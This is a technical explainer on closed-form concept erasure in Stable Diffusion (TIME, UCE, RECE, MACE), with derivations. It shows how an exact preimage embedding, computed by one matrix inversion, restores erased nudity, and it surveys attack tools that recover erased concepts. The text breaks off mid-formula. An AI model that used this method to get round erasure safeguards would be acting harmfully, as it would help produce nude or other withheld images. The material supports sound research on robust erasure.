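# Iterative closed-form concept erasure in text-to-image models

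## How text steers an image generator, and what it means to erase a concept

Concept erasure alters a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer produces a given object, style, person or kind of content. A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. It learns from enormous collections of captioned images from the internet, and can then reproduce much of what those collections contain, including pornography and the styles of living artists. A developer who wants to remove one of these abilities can train the model again on cleaner data, which is very expensive, or alter the finished model.

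Some methods alter a trained model without training it further. They replace weights (the numbers learned in training) with new values found by solving an equation, which takes seconds. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECE, a method that computes an input that still makes the altered model produce the unwanted concept, erases that input with the same kind of equation, and then repeats both steps. Both steps work on the small part of the generator through which text enters.

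### From noise to picture

Gong and colleagues edit Stable Diffusion 1.4, a latent diffusion model whose developers published its weights in 2022. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design. An autoencoder translates between pictures and a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours becomes a 64 by 64 by 4 array, which has one forty-eighth as many numbers. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which a network called the U-Net uses to generate a latent.

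In training, the developers add a random amount of noise to the latent of a real image and adjust the U-Net until it predicts that noise well from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the caption. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise and the program subtracts a little of it. After about fifty steps, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the clean latent into a picture.

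At each step the U-Net makes two predictions, one with the prompt $y$ and one with no text, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, y) - \epsilon(z_t)], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the text's influence on the image by pushing it towards whatever distinguishes the prompt from no prompt.

### Where the text comes in

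The first version of Stable Diffusion uses CLIP ViT-L/14 as its text encoder, a network already trained to match pictures with captions. According to the *stable diffusion v1 1* model card from CompVis, the group that published the weights, the encoder stays fixed while the U-Net is trained. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Translation of Text Embedding via Delta Vector to Suppress Strongly Entangled Content* (2025) notes that one word may need several tokens. The encoder then gives each token its own vector, called a text embedding.

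*STEDiff* (2026) uses the prompt "a man riding a bicycle" as an example. The tokenizer turns it into a start marker, five word tokens, and an end marker repeated until the sequence has 77 positions. Each embedding draws context only from the tokens before it, so the vector for "bicycle" also carries some information about "man" and "riding", and the end marker carries much of the meaning of the whole prompt. A single end marker, without the words, is enough to generate a similar image. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) notes that the U-Net draws on all 77 positions, including the padding. A word's meaning is therefore spread across several vectors, and removing one of them would not erase it.

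The embeddings reach the picture through the cross-attention layers of the U-Net. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of token $i$. Each layer has two matrices that turn it into a key and a value,

$$k_i = W_K e_i, \qquad v_i = W_V e_i,$$

while every location in the half-finished image yields a query $q$. The layer compares the query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted mixture of the values:

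$$\text{output}(q) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_1}{\sqrt{d}}, \frac{q \cdot k_2}{\sqrt{d}}, \dots\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Roughly speaking, the keys settle where in the picture a word has its effect, and the values settle what the effect is.

The key and value matrices (written $W$ where the difference between them does not matter) are convenient to edit. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), an early paper on changing them by formula, notes that keys and values depend on neither the diffusion step nor the image, so an editor can compute new matrices once, separately for each layer, without generating any images. The step from embedding to key or value is also linear, so finding a matrix that sends one vector to a chosen target and leaves others alone is a least-squares problem with an exact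 answer. Almost nothing else in the generator allows this. The matrices also make up only 2.23% of the U-Net's parameters, according to Gong and colleagues, or about 19 million of the 860 million that CompVis states.

Cross-attention may not be the right place to edit every concept. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a "gateway to the prompt". In two similar generated pictures of a car, the U-Net's cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word "car", while the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed either way. The paper's own method, ESD, trains the model to steer away from a concept and has two versions. For an artist's style, it retrains only cross-attention, because the other layers also hold what that style shares with similar styles. For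 nudity, it retrains everything except cross-attention, because nude images often arise from prompts that never mention nudity, and this version worked best for nudity in the paper's tests. RECE edits only the cross-attention key and value matrices, even for nudity. This could still work because every prompt passes through those matrices, but the edit has to reach embeddings far from the word itself.

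Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model, can't be assumed to hold for other designs until someone repeats them there. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that ESD does not carry over to Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different generation scheme, flow matching. Newer work such as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) addresses flow-matching models specifically.

### Erasure and its alternatives

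*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) uses "concept erasure" to include interventions during generation. A narrower sense, in which erasure changes the model itself, is more useful here because the case for RECE and related methods depends on the difference between changing the model and intervening during generation.

The most obvious alternative is to filter the training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this, using 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues found that, given the same set of risky prompts, version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Filtering out one kind of unwanted content can also expose another or introduce new biases, as in cases cited by *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023).

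Another approach leaves the model unchanged and checks its output. Stable Diffusion shipped with a safety checker, a classifier that replaces suspicious images with black ones. A third approach intervenes during generation. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) adds an extra noise prediction to the guidance formula, based on a list of unwanted concepts such as "hate, harassment, violence", and steers the image away from them wherever it drifts toward them. This method needs no training, and users can set its strength.

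The checker and the guidance are both code that runs beside the weights, so anyone who downloads an open model can delete them. Schramowski and colleagues found a public image site already generating pictures that the checker would have withheld. Gandikota, Gong and their respective colleagues argue for editing the weights for this reason: if the ability is gone, there is nothing to switch off. This is a good answer to the problem of deletion, but it does not show that editing removes the ability. Open weights also help an attacker, who can use the edited model to search for inputs that still work. The ESD paper's abstract claims that a user with the weights cannot circumvent the erasure. This was too strong, since Kim and Qi describe several attacks that recover erased concepts, some of them without any access to the U-Net.

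An erasure method must therefore meet three demands. It must remove the concept from images generated with ordinary prompts, prevent prompts designed to recover the concept from succeeding, and leave images of everything else unchanged. These demands conflict. On the project page for ESD, Gandikota and colleagues concede that for whole object classes and some styles, they had to trade off complete erasure against damage to other concepts.

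### How researchers measure success

The standard test for nudity is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues assembled. They chose 26 keywords covering seven kinds of content, from hate to illegal activity, and searched a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images. For each keyword, they kept the prompts behind up to 250 of the top results, which left 4,703 prompts after they removed duplicates. Only 1.5% of these count as toxic in their wording, so I2P tests whether a model produces inappropriate images without being asked to. This makes it a hard test for an erasure method that starts from a single word.

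Gong and colleagues generate one image per prompt and run NudeNet, a detector of body parts, on the results, counting every detection with a confidence of at least 0.6. The unedited model scores 646, but 342 of those detections are feet, bellies and armpits, so a method can lower its score considerably just by covering these parts. Totals from different papers are not directly comparable either. Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 *images* with exposed parts from the same model and prompts, which is inconsistent with 646 *parts* unless the settings differed, and Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia.

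To test whether an object has been erased, researchers run an image classifier on pictures that should show the object and measure how often the classifier recognises it. They also check whether it still recognises other classes. In the Unified Concept Editing paper, Gandikota and colleagues generate 500 images for each of ten classes. In Gong and colleagues' version of the test, the classifier recognises 97.4% of the unedited model's golf balls but only 15.6% of its cassette players, so a fall to zero is much stronger evidence of erasure for golf balls. The classifier also has a fixed list of labels, and a picture it no longer labels as a church may still contain most of one.

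Artistic style has no such detector, so researchers usually use LPIPS, a perceptual distance between two images, to compare the original and edited models' outputs for the same prompt. The distance should be large for the erased artist and small for all other artists, and Gong and colleagues subtract the second distance from the first to get an overall score. Because LPIPS measures how much a picture has changed but not in what way, a model edited to erase Van Gogh would score as a partial success even if it produced a different but equally Van Gogh-like picture.

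To check that ordinary images survive, researchers use about 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, as prompts. The CLIP score measures how well each generated image matches its caption, but it does not detect changes that keep the subject. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 50 artists at once, the CLIP score fell only from 31.32 to 31.22, although the same prompts now gave visibly different pictures, with an LPIPS distance of 0.22.

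The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two collections of images by the statistics of the features that a neural network extracts from them. A lower score means the collections are more alike, but what that shows depends on which images are used as the reference. In the paper on Unified Concept Editing, the unedited model has an FID of 14.49, so the reference must be something other than its own output, presumably the real COCO photographs. An edited model can therefore score better than the original, and one does after five erasures, at 14.30. Gong and colleagues instead measure the distance to the unedited model's images, so zero would mean no change, and their figures run from about 2 to 17. This second kind of score measures side effects more directly, and the two kinds are not comparable. Neither tracks people's preferences very well. In Schramowski and colleagues' user study,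 people slightly preferred the images made under safety guidance, although FID had risen from 14.43 to as much as 18.76.

COCO can also miss damage from an erasure, because its captions describe street scenes and kitchens, while the concepts most likely to be damaged are those closely related to the erased one. Kim and Qi give the example that removing Van Gogh may affect other Impressionists, and they call such effects under-studied.

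The attack success rate measures how well the erasure holds up against prompts designed to bring the concept back. It is the share of those prompts that make the edited model produce the erased content. Gong and colleagues start from 143 I2P prompts with a high nudity score and apply three attack tools: P4D and UnlearnDiff, which use the edited model's own weights, and Ring-A-Bell, which does not. They count an attack as successful at a NudeNet confidence of 0.45, a lower threshold than the 0.6 used for the I2P count, so more attacks qualify as successes. A low rate may mean that the erasure was thorough or that the attack was weak. For example, against a model they had edited with a method called Selective Amnesia, Ring-A-Bell succeeded 22.5% of the time and P4D 78.9%.

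### Blocking the word and blocking the concept

RECE builds on Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a single closed-form edit. UCE computes new key and value matrices so that the model processes the word "nudity" like an empty text. When prompted with that word, the edited model produces landscapes or other unrelated images, so the erasure passes the simplest test.

Gong and colleagues then bypassed the word "nudity" by giving the U-Net a vector directly, since it accepts vectors that no prompt has produced. They computed one that the edited matrices turn into nearly the same keys and values that the original matrices had given for "nudity". When they fed it to the edited model in place of a text embedding, they got nude images again. The edit had changed the keys and values for one vector, but others could still produce nearly the original ones, so a method for removing the concept has to find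 and deal with those vectors too.

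## Removing a concept with one closed-form edit

UCE grew out of TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), a method that *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* introduced for changing an image generator's defaults. For example, Stable Diffusion generates red roses for the prompt "a pack of roses", which doesn't specify a color. To make blue the default, a developer supplies "a pack of roses" as the source prompt and "a pack of blue roses" as the destination prompt. TIME then changes the key and value matrices so that the source prompt yields roughly the keys and values of the destination prompt.

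The two prompts differ in length, so TIME pairs their tokens by word. It pairs "roses" with "roses" and discards "blue". The colour still gets through, because the text encoder has already mixed "blue" into the embedding of the word that follows it. Let $c_i$ be an embedding from the source prompt, $c_i^*$ its partner from the destination prompt, and $W_{\text{old}}$ an original key or value matrix. TIME chooses the new matrix $W$ that minimises

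$$\sum_i \|W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^*\|^2 + \lambda_2 \|W - W_{\text{old}}\|_F^2 .$$

The first term pulls the key or value of each source embedding towards that of its destination. The second sums the squared changes to the matrix entries, which keeps $W$ near $W_{\text{old}}$. $\lambda_2$ sets the balance between the two terms.

In tests on 104 such edits, CLIP classified 88% of the images for the source prompt as showing the new default. The change also spread to related prompts. An edit that turns "a dog" into "a green dog", for example, should also make a puppy green. On prompts of this kind, the new default appeared in 69% of images, up from 12% before editing. Prompts that should have stayed the same, such as "a cat", gave the right result 68% of the time, down from 90%. With 82 edits made at once, the share of correct results on these prompts fell to 47%.

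### The objective and its solution

Gandikota and colleagues wanted to make many edits at once. They considered it a weakness that TIME's second term protects every direction of the embedding space equally, whether or not any concept of interest lies there. An edit that makes doctors female might therefore make teachers female too. They added a list of concepts whose keys and values the edit should leave unchanged.

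Gong and colleagues write the resulting objective with all its weights showing. For a set $E$ of targets $c_i$ with anchors $c_i^*$, and a preserved set $P$ of embeddings $c_j$, UCE minimises

$$\sum_{i \in E} \|W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^*\|^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{j \in P} \|W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j\|^2 + \lambda_2 \|W - W_{\text{old}}\|_F^2 .$$

The first sum redirects each target to its anchor, the harmless concept that replaces it. The second penalises any change to the keys and values of the preserved concepts. The last term, taken from TIME, keeps the matrix close to the old one in the directions that neither list covers. Gong and colleagues set both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.1.

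Since the objective is a sum of squares in the entries of $W$, it has a single lowest point, where its gradient is zero:

$$2\sum_{i \in E} (W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^*)\, c_i^T + 2\lambda_1 \sum_{j \in P} (W - W_{\text{old}})\, c_j c_j^T + 2\lambda_2 (W - W_{\text{old}}) = 0 .$$

Two of these terms contain the difference $W - W_{\text{old}}$, multiplied by matrices that do not depend on the targets. It is convenient to collect those matrices under one name,

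$$A = \lambda_1 \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^T + \lambda_2 I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Moving everything with $W$ to the left gives

$$W \Big( \sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^T + A \Big) = W_{\text{old}} \Big( \sum_{i \in E} c_i^* c_i^T + A \Big),$$

and multiplying by an inverse gives the solution:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} \Big( \sum_{i \in E} c_i^* c_i^T + A \Big) \Big( \sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^T + A \Big)^{-1} .$$

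The inverse exists because $\lambda_2 I$ is positive definite and the other terms are positive semidefinite. The objective in the main text of the UCE paper has neither weights nor a third term. Each concept raises the rank of the matrix by at most one, so the matrix has no inverse when there are fewer concepts than embedding dimensions (768 in Stable Diffusion 1.4). The paper's appendix fixes this by adding every coordinate direction to the preserved set. The outer products of those directions, weighted by $\lambda_2$, sum to $\lambda_2 I$. TIME is therefore the special case of UCE in which the preserved set contains only the coordinate directions.

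Recent work still starts from this objective. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) restates its redirecting and preserving terms under the name "additive closed-form concept erasure" and argues that such edits have geometric limits on both precision and preservation.

### Choosing the vectors and the anchors

The formula takes vectors, so a developer must choose which vectors represent the concept's words. For a concept of several tokens, Gandikota and colleagues apply the edit to the last token, aligning it with the anchor's last token. This is sensible with CLIP because the vector for the last token of "Kelly McKernan" also carries information about the tokens before it. However, the edit has no term for "Kelly" or the end markers, so the outputs for their vectors change only to the extent that they resemble the last token's vector.

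A word's embedding also depends on the rest of the prompt, so an edit made for "nudity" by itself affects "nudity" at the end of a long sentence only to the extent that the two vectors are similar. To partly address this, the TIME paper repeats each pair of prompts inside three templates, "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of", and includes all the resulting tokens in the sum. On eight validation edits, this raised the success rate on related prompts from 60.2% to 67.8%, while the share of neighbouring prompts that stayed correct fell from 67.8% to 65.4%. The same tests support editing keys as well as values, because editing the values alone lowered the success rate on related prompts to 59.8%.

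The anchor determines what appears in place of the target. Gandikota and colleagues redirect an artist's name to "art", and they redirect "nudity" to the empty text. They call the second kind of edit moderation, but the algebra is identical. When they erase artists, they preserve other artists, with up to 1,000 erased and preserved artists in total. When they erase objects such as a French horn, they preserve nothing explicitly, to see how much the edit interferes with other concepts when they are unprotected.

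UCE already repeats its edit for one purpose, balancing the genders or races shown in images of a profession. It generates images, measures the proportions, adjusts the target values and edits again, moving each profession into the preserved set once it is balanced. For erasure, UCE edits only once because the anchor fixes the target values in advance.

### One matrix for every layer

The solution has a consequence that is easy to miss when it is written out for one layer at a time. Everything to the right of $W_{\text{old}}$ depends only on the embeddings and the two weights. The edit therefore has the form

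$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}}\, M,$$

with the same matrix $M$ for the keys and values of all 16 cross-attention layers. This and the rest of the algebra below follow from the published formula, although neither UCE's paper nor RECE's writes the edit in this way.

For a single target $c$ with anchor $c^*$, $M$ has a short form. The first bracket in the solution equals the second plus $(c^* - c)\,c^T$, so

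$$M = I + (c^* - c)\, c^T (A + c c^T)^{-1} .$$

Now define the number $s = c^T A^{-1} c$. Multiplying out gives $c^T A^{-1} (A + c c^T) = (1 + s)\, c^T$, and hence $c^T (A + c c^T)^{-1} = c^T A^{-1} / (1 + s)$. Substituting this,

$$M = I + \frac{(c^* - c)\, c^T A^{-1}}{1 + s} .$$

Applied to the target itself, the matrix gives a mixture:

$$M c = \frac{1}{1+s}\, c + \frac{s}{1+s}\, c^* .$$

After the edit, a fraction $1/(1+s)$ of the target's original keys and values remains, and the anchor's keys and values make up the rest. With no preserved set, $s = \|c\|^2/\lambda_2$, so an embedding with a larger norm or a smaller $\lambda_2$ makes the erasure more complete. The image need not change in proportion, because the keys pass through a nonlinear softmax and dozens of further layers process the result.

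Multiplying an embedding by $W_{\text{old}} M$ is the same as multiplying it first by $M$ and then by $W_{\text{old}}$. UCE is therefore equivalent to a linear filter on the text embeddings, placed between the text encoder and an unchanged U-Net. But the filter is folded into 32 weight matrices, so there is no separate piece of code to delete. With several targets, the formula for $M$ is longer, but the same $M$ still works for every layer.

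### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates. Let the target be $c = (1, 0)$ and the anchor $c^* = (0, 1)$, with $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ and no preserved set. Then $A = 0.1\,I$, its inverse is $10\,I$, and $s = 10$. The matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1/11 & 0 \\ 10/11 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M c = \left( \tfrac{1}{11},\ \tfrac{10}{11} \right).$$

In the edited model, the target becomes ten parts anchor and one part target. The anchor stays at $(0, 1)$. Because $M$ is invertible, it also maps some vector to $c$.

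A related concept might have the embedding $x = (0.8, 0.6)$. The edit moves it to about $(0.07, 1.33)$, which points almost in the anchor's direction, so the edit nearly erases a concept it was not meant to remove. The two-dimensional example exaggerates this side effect, because a concept can differ from the target only along the anchor's direction. In 768 dimensions, a concept can also differ from the target in hundreds of directions that the edit leaves unchanged, and many concepts can have almost no overlap with the target.

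The example probably also exaggerates how much of the target survives. It gives $c$ a length of one, and the TIME paper's experiments suggest that real embeddings are much longer. Raising $\lambda_2$ from 0.1 to 100 reduced TIME's success rate on related prompts only from 67.8% to 62.5%. With embeddings of length one, a weight of 100 would have cancelled nearly the whole edit. If the squared length of a real embedding is in the hundreds, less than a thousandth of the target's own vector remains at $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. That would fit the finding that the word "nudity" alone produces landscapes.

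### What happens to nearby words

For any embedding $x$, whether or not it belongs to the target,

$$M x = x + g(x)\,(c^* - c), \qquad g(x) = \frac{c^T A^{-1} x}{1 + s} .$$

Every word therefore moves along the same line, from the target towards the anchor, and $g(x)$ measures how far. Without a preserved set, $g(x)$ is the overlap $c^T x$ divided by $\|c\|^2 + \lambda_2$. Each word then moves in proportion to its overlap with the target, so a perpendicular word does not move, and a word with a negative overlap moves the other way and gains some of the target.

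This explains why TIME's edits reached puppies and also damaged some cats. For erasure, the spread is helpful when the nearby word is a synonym of "nudity" and harmful when it is a related but harmless word, but the formula depends only on the overlap and does not separate the two cases. The anchor has no influence on $g(x)$, but a word moves by $g(x)$ times the length of $c^* - c$, so an anchor close to the target disturbs the neighbours less. This favours replacing an artist with "art" rather than with something remote, and makes the empty text a less obvious choice. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* likewise describes the anchor as a semantically similar surrogate.

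Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, describe a trade-off in TIME, UCE and RECE alike: weak edits leave traces of the concept and strong ones degrade the images. For a single target with no preserved set, the algebra gives one reason. A neighbour's movement relative to the target's is

$$\frac{g(x)}{g(c)} = \frac{c^T x}{\|c\|^2},$$

and $\lambda_2$ has dropped out. Turning $\lambda_2$ up or down makes the whole edit weaker or stronger without making it any more selective. TIME's results fit this, although TIME edits several vectors at once and the formula holds exactly only for one. At $\lambda_2 = 100{,}000$, more of the neighbouring prompts stayed correct (74.5%, up from 65.4%), but the success rate on related prompts had halved to 33.1%.

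The preserved set does change the ratio. Suppose we add one preserved concept to the example, $p = (0.71, 0.71)$, which lies halfway between target and anchor, with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$. Protecting $p$ lowers $g(p)$ from 0.64 to 0.42, so $p$ moves about a third less. But $s$ also falls from 10 to 7.5, and the surviving fraction of the target rises from 9% to 12%. Protecting a concept that overlaps with the target always weakens the erasure, because the penalty limits change in a direction they share. A larger $\lambda_1$ would protect $p$ better but leave more of the target behind.

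Preserving a list of concepts can also protect concepts that are not on it. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists while preserving varying numbers of others, then looked at 100 artists who were on neither list. When they preserved at least 500 artists, the edit caused almost no interference with these 100. Presumably the 500 names cover most of the directions in which artists' names differ, so a new name mostly falls within what they already protect. A developer who erases "nudity" has no comparable list, since it is much less clear which concepts are close to it and need protection.

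### Why the edit takes about a second

A program only has to run the text encoder on a few phrases, build two 768 × 768 matrices, invert one of them, and multiply the result into each key and value matrix. Even a long preserved set adds little computation, because it enters only through the sum of the products $c_j c_j^T$, a matrix whose size doesn't depend on the number of concepts.

TIME takes about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Gong and colleagues timed UCE at 1.2 seconds on a somewhat faster card, where ESD's training took 3,720 seconds, just over an hour. Gandikota and colleagues report only that UCE takes "less than 1 minute". An alternative tested in the TIME paper, training the text encoder to produce the desired keys and values while leaving the U-Net unchanged, took ten minutes and often produced incoherent images. Speed matters for erasure mainly because it makes it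 practical to search for what an edit missed and then edit again, which would be difficult if each edit took an hour.

### The same algebra inside a longer method

In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues use the same least-squares formula but first apply it to the words around the target. They did this because the other tokens in a prompt carry traces of the target word. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end marker, the model still drew a puppy from those traces. To erase "airplane", the first step maps the keys and values of the surrounding words to the ones they have when "sky" replaces "airplane". This step leaves the target's own keys and values unchanged, to protect other concepts that share the phrase. MACE also replaces the hand-picked preserved set with sums computed once from COCO captions and stored.

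MACE then handles the target word itself by training a LoRA module, a small low-rank addition to the weights, for each concept. It generates eight images of the concept, marks the region where the object appears, and trains the module to reduce the attention that the target's tokens receive there. The training concentrates on the later part of denoising because early on, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker, for example, is only the outline of a face, and interfering then would also affect other people called Paul.

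A second closed-form solution merges the modules into a single matrix, fitted to reproduce each module's output on its own concept while leaving the COCO embeddings in place. This avoids the interference that Lu and colleagues found when they averaged the modules, and they erase up to 100 concepts this way. MACE is slower than a purely closed-form edit, but it treats the target and its surroundings separately. UCE uses one formula for both, and its results depend on how much the embeddings overlap.

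## Finding an embedding that brings the concept back

UCE changes how the U-Net responds to the word "nudity", but leaves almost 98% of the network's weights as they were. Gong and colleagues therefore looked for another vector that could do what the word used to do. They call it a derived embedding, written $c'$, and choose it so that its keys and values in the edited model match those of the target $c$ in the original model:

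$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \|W_i^{\text{new}} c' - W_i^{\text{old}} c\|^2 .$$

The index $i$ runs over the 32 key and value matrices. UCE's edit fixes the vectors and solves for a matrix, whereas this search fixes the matrices and solves for a vector. It is still a least-squares problem. At the minimum the gradient is zero,

$$\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\,T} \left( W_i^{\text{new}} c' - W_i^{\text{old}} c \right) = 0 ,$$

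and rearranging gives

$$c' = \Big( \sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\,T} W_i^{\text{new}} \Big)^{-1} \Big( \sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\,T} W_i^{\text{old}} \Big)\, c .$$

The search requires inverting one 768 × 768 matrix and doesn't generate any images. The version RECE uses in practice also penalises long vectors, but the argument for the method starts from the search without this penalty.

Gong and colleagues gave the UCE model the vector from the plain search, and it generated nude images again, though it no longer did so for the word "nudity". The vector from the search with the size penalty had the same effect. They report no success rate for this test, but the algebra of the edit shows that the plain search had to succeed.

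### Why the match is exact

The search has many more equations than unknowns. The key and value matrices hold about 19 million numbers in rows of 768, which makes about 25,000 rows, and each row gives one equation for the 768 coordinates of $c'$. Normally no vector would satisfy all of them. Here one does, because UCE multiplies every matrix by the same $M$. Gong and colleagues do not mention this, but it follows from their formula. Substituting $W_i^{\text{new}} = W_i^{\text{old}} M$ turns the search into

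$$\min_{c'} \sum_i \|W_i^{\text{old}} (M c' - c)\|^2 ,$$

and all the terms vanish together when $M c' = c$. If $M$ has an inverse, the vector $M^{-1} c$ is therefore an exact preimage of the target: it reproduces the target's original keys and values in every layer with no error.

The closed-form solution gives the same vector. Write $G$ for the sum of the products $W_i^{\text{old}\,T} W_i^{\text{old}}$. Then

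$$c' = (M^T G M)^{-1} M^T G\, c = M^{-1} c .$$

This step requires $G$ to be invertible, which it is if the original matrices, stacked vertically, have full column rank. This means that only the zero embedding produces zero keys and values in every layer. The stacked matrix has 25,000 rows and 768 columns, so it very likely has full column rank. Gong and colleagues infer from the objective's convexity that the minimum is unique, but a convex objective can have several minimizers unless a further condition, such as full column rank here, rules that out. *SPEED* (2025), which introduces a later erasure method, makes a similar full-rank assumption in a proof about UCE.

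The other condition is that $M$ itself has an inverse. *SPEED* and *Empty SPACE* (2026), which presents an iterative closed-form method, both note that the $\lambda_2$ term makes the second bracket in UCE's formula invertible. But $M$ is the product of two brackets, and the first contains $c^* c^T$, which can cancel part of $A$. For a single target, it is easy to see when this happens. Define

$$t = c^T A^{-1} c^* ,$$

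which is the number $s$ from the previous section with the anchor in place of the second $c$. The determinant of $M$ is $(1+t)/(1+s)$, so $M$ has an inverse unless $t$ is exactly $-1$. Since $M$ differs from the identity by a matrix of rank one, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse directly:

$$M^{-1} = I - \frac{(c^* - c)\, c^T A^{-1}}{1 + t}, \qquad c' = M^{-1} c = c + \frac{s}{1+t}\,(c - c^*) .$$

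The edit moves every vector along the direction from target to anchor. As long as $t$ is greater than $-1$, the exact preimage of the target is therefore the target shifted away from the anchor, just far enough that the edit moves it back.

In the two-dimensional example, with $c = (1, 0)$, $c^* = (0, 1)$ and no preserved set, $s = 10$ and $t = 0$, so

$$c' = (1, 0) + 10\,(1, -1) = (11, -10) .$$

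The edit turns the first coordinate into $11 \times \tfrac{1}{11} = 1$ and the second into $11 \times \tfrac{10}{11} - 10 = 0$, so the result is the original target.

This vector is almost fifteen times as long as the target. In a real model the length depends heavily on how much the target and anchor overlap, because without a preserved set

$$\frac{s}{1+t} = \frac{\|c\|^2}{\lambda_2 + c^T c^*} .$$

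Suppose the two embeddings have the same length, with a squared length in the hundreds, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. The factor is then almost exactly 2, and the exact preimage is $3c - 2c^*$, about 2.6 times as long as the target. If the embeddings were perpendicular, the factor would be in the thousands. As the previous section showed, an anchor close to the target does less damage to neighbouring concepts, but it also leaves the exact preimage closer to the embeddings that ordinary words produce.

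The same inverse undoes the edit for every other vector. If someone applied $M^{-1}$ to all 77 embeddings of a prompt, and to those of the empty text used for guidance, the edited model would produce the same picture as the original model from the same noise, apart from rounding errors. An invertible edit of this kind changes which inputs lead to which pictures, but the model can still produce every picture it could before.

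### Edits without an exact preimage

A preserved set can put the exact preimage somewhere else entirely. The previous section added a preserved concept halfway between target and anchor, with $\lambda_1 = 0.1$. This lowers $s$ to 7.5 and $t$ to $-2.5$, so the exact preimage becomes

$$c' = (1, 0) - 5\,(1, -1) = (-4, 5) ,$$

which lies beyond the anchor instead of beyond the target. With a smaller weight of $\lambda_1 = 0.02$, it is $(56, -55)$. At exactly 0.025, $t$ equals $-1$ and the matrix is

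$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.9 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Every embedding now maps to a multiple of $(0.1, 0.9)$, so none maps to $(1, 0)$ and the target has no exact preimage. UCE would produce such a singular matrix only by coincidence, but a nearly singular one already makes the exact preimage extremely long.

Other edits are singular by design. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), a study of how neural networks suppress overlapping features, analyses the projection $P = I - vv^T$, where $v$ is a unit vector. This projection sends $v$ to zero, and no input can produce $v$ again. It also shrinks every vector that overlaps with $v$. A unit vector whose overlap with $v$ is $\rho$ shrinks to length $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, so an overlap of 0.8 leaves a length of 0.6. Another linear map could send $v$ to zero and leave that second vector unchanged, but it would have to stretch some other vector by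 a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is about 1.67 in this case and grows as the two directions get closer.

An edit for image generators can be singular in a similar way. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, require the weight change to have no effect at all on the preserved concepts. Let $r$ be what remains of the target after subtracting its projection onto the space that the preserved concepts span. For one target, their solution amounts to

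$$M = I + \frac{(c^* - c)\, r^T}{\|r\|^2} ,$$

which sends the target exactly to the anchor. Its determinant is $r^T c^* / \|r\|^2$, so $M$ is singular if the anchor is a combination of preserved concepts. They build the anchor by projecting the target onto a space of safe concepts, and if all of those are also on the preserved list, the condition holds. No embedding can then reproduce the target's old keys and values.

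Even so, the concept may still be recoverable after a singular edit, because the model can draw a recognisable nude without exactly the old keys and values. In this case, the closest vector that the edit can still produce is $\|r\|$ away from the target. If the preserved concepts together come close to spanning the target, this distance is small, and the closest vector could work almost as well as the target.

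### Does regeneration show that the erasure failed?

The derived embedding makes the edited model draw nudes, as the word "nudity" did in the original model, so Gong and colleagues call it the "actual representation" of the concept in the edited model. Because this representation remains, they conclude that UCE's erasure is incomplete and that the derived embedding needs erasing too.

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument a year earlier in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They learned new input tokens that recovered concepts from models protected by seven erasure methods, including UCE. They concluded that the concepts were still in the models, "remapped to new embeddings", and that the methods acted more like input filters.

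The first premise of Gong and colleagues' argument is true, but the algebra makes it true of far too many edits. Suppose that a developer multiplied all the key and value matrices by a random invertible matrix. The model would almost certainly respond to every prompt with nonsense, yet the exact preimage of "nudity" would still produce nudes. RECE's own final model is open to the same objection. Each round multiplies the matrices once more, so that after $n$ rounds

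$$W_{\text{final}} = W_{\text{old}}\, M_0 M_1 \cdots M_n ,$$

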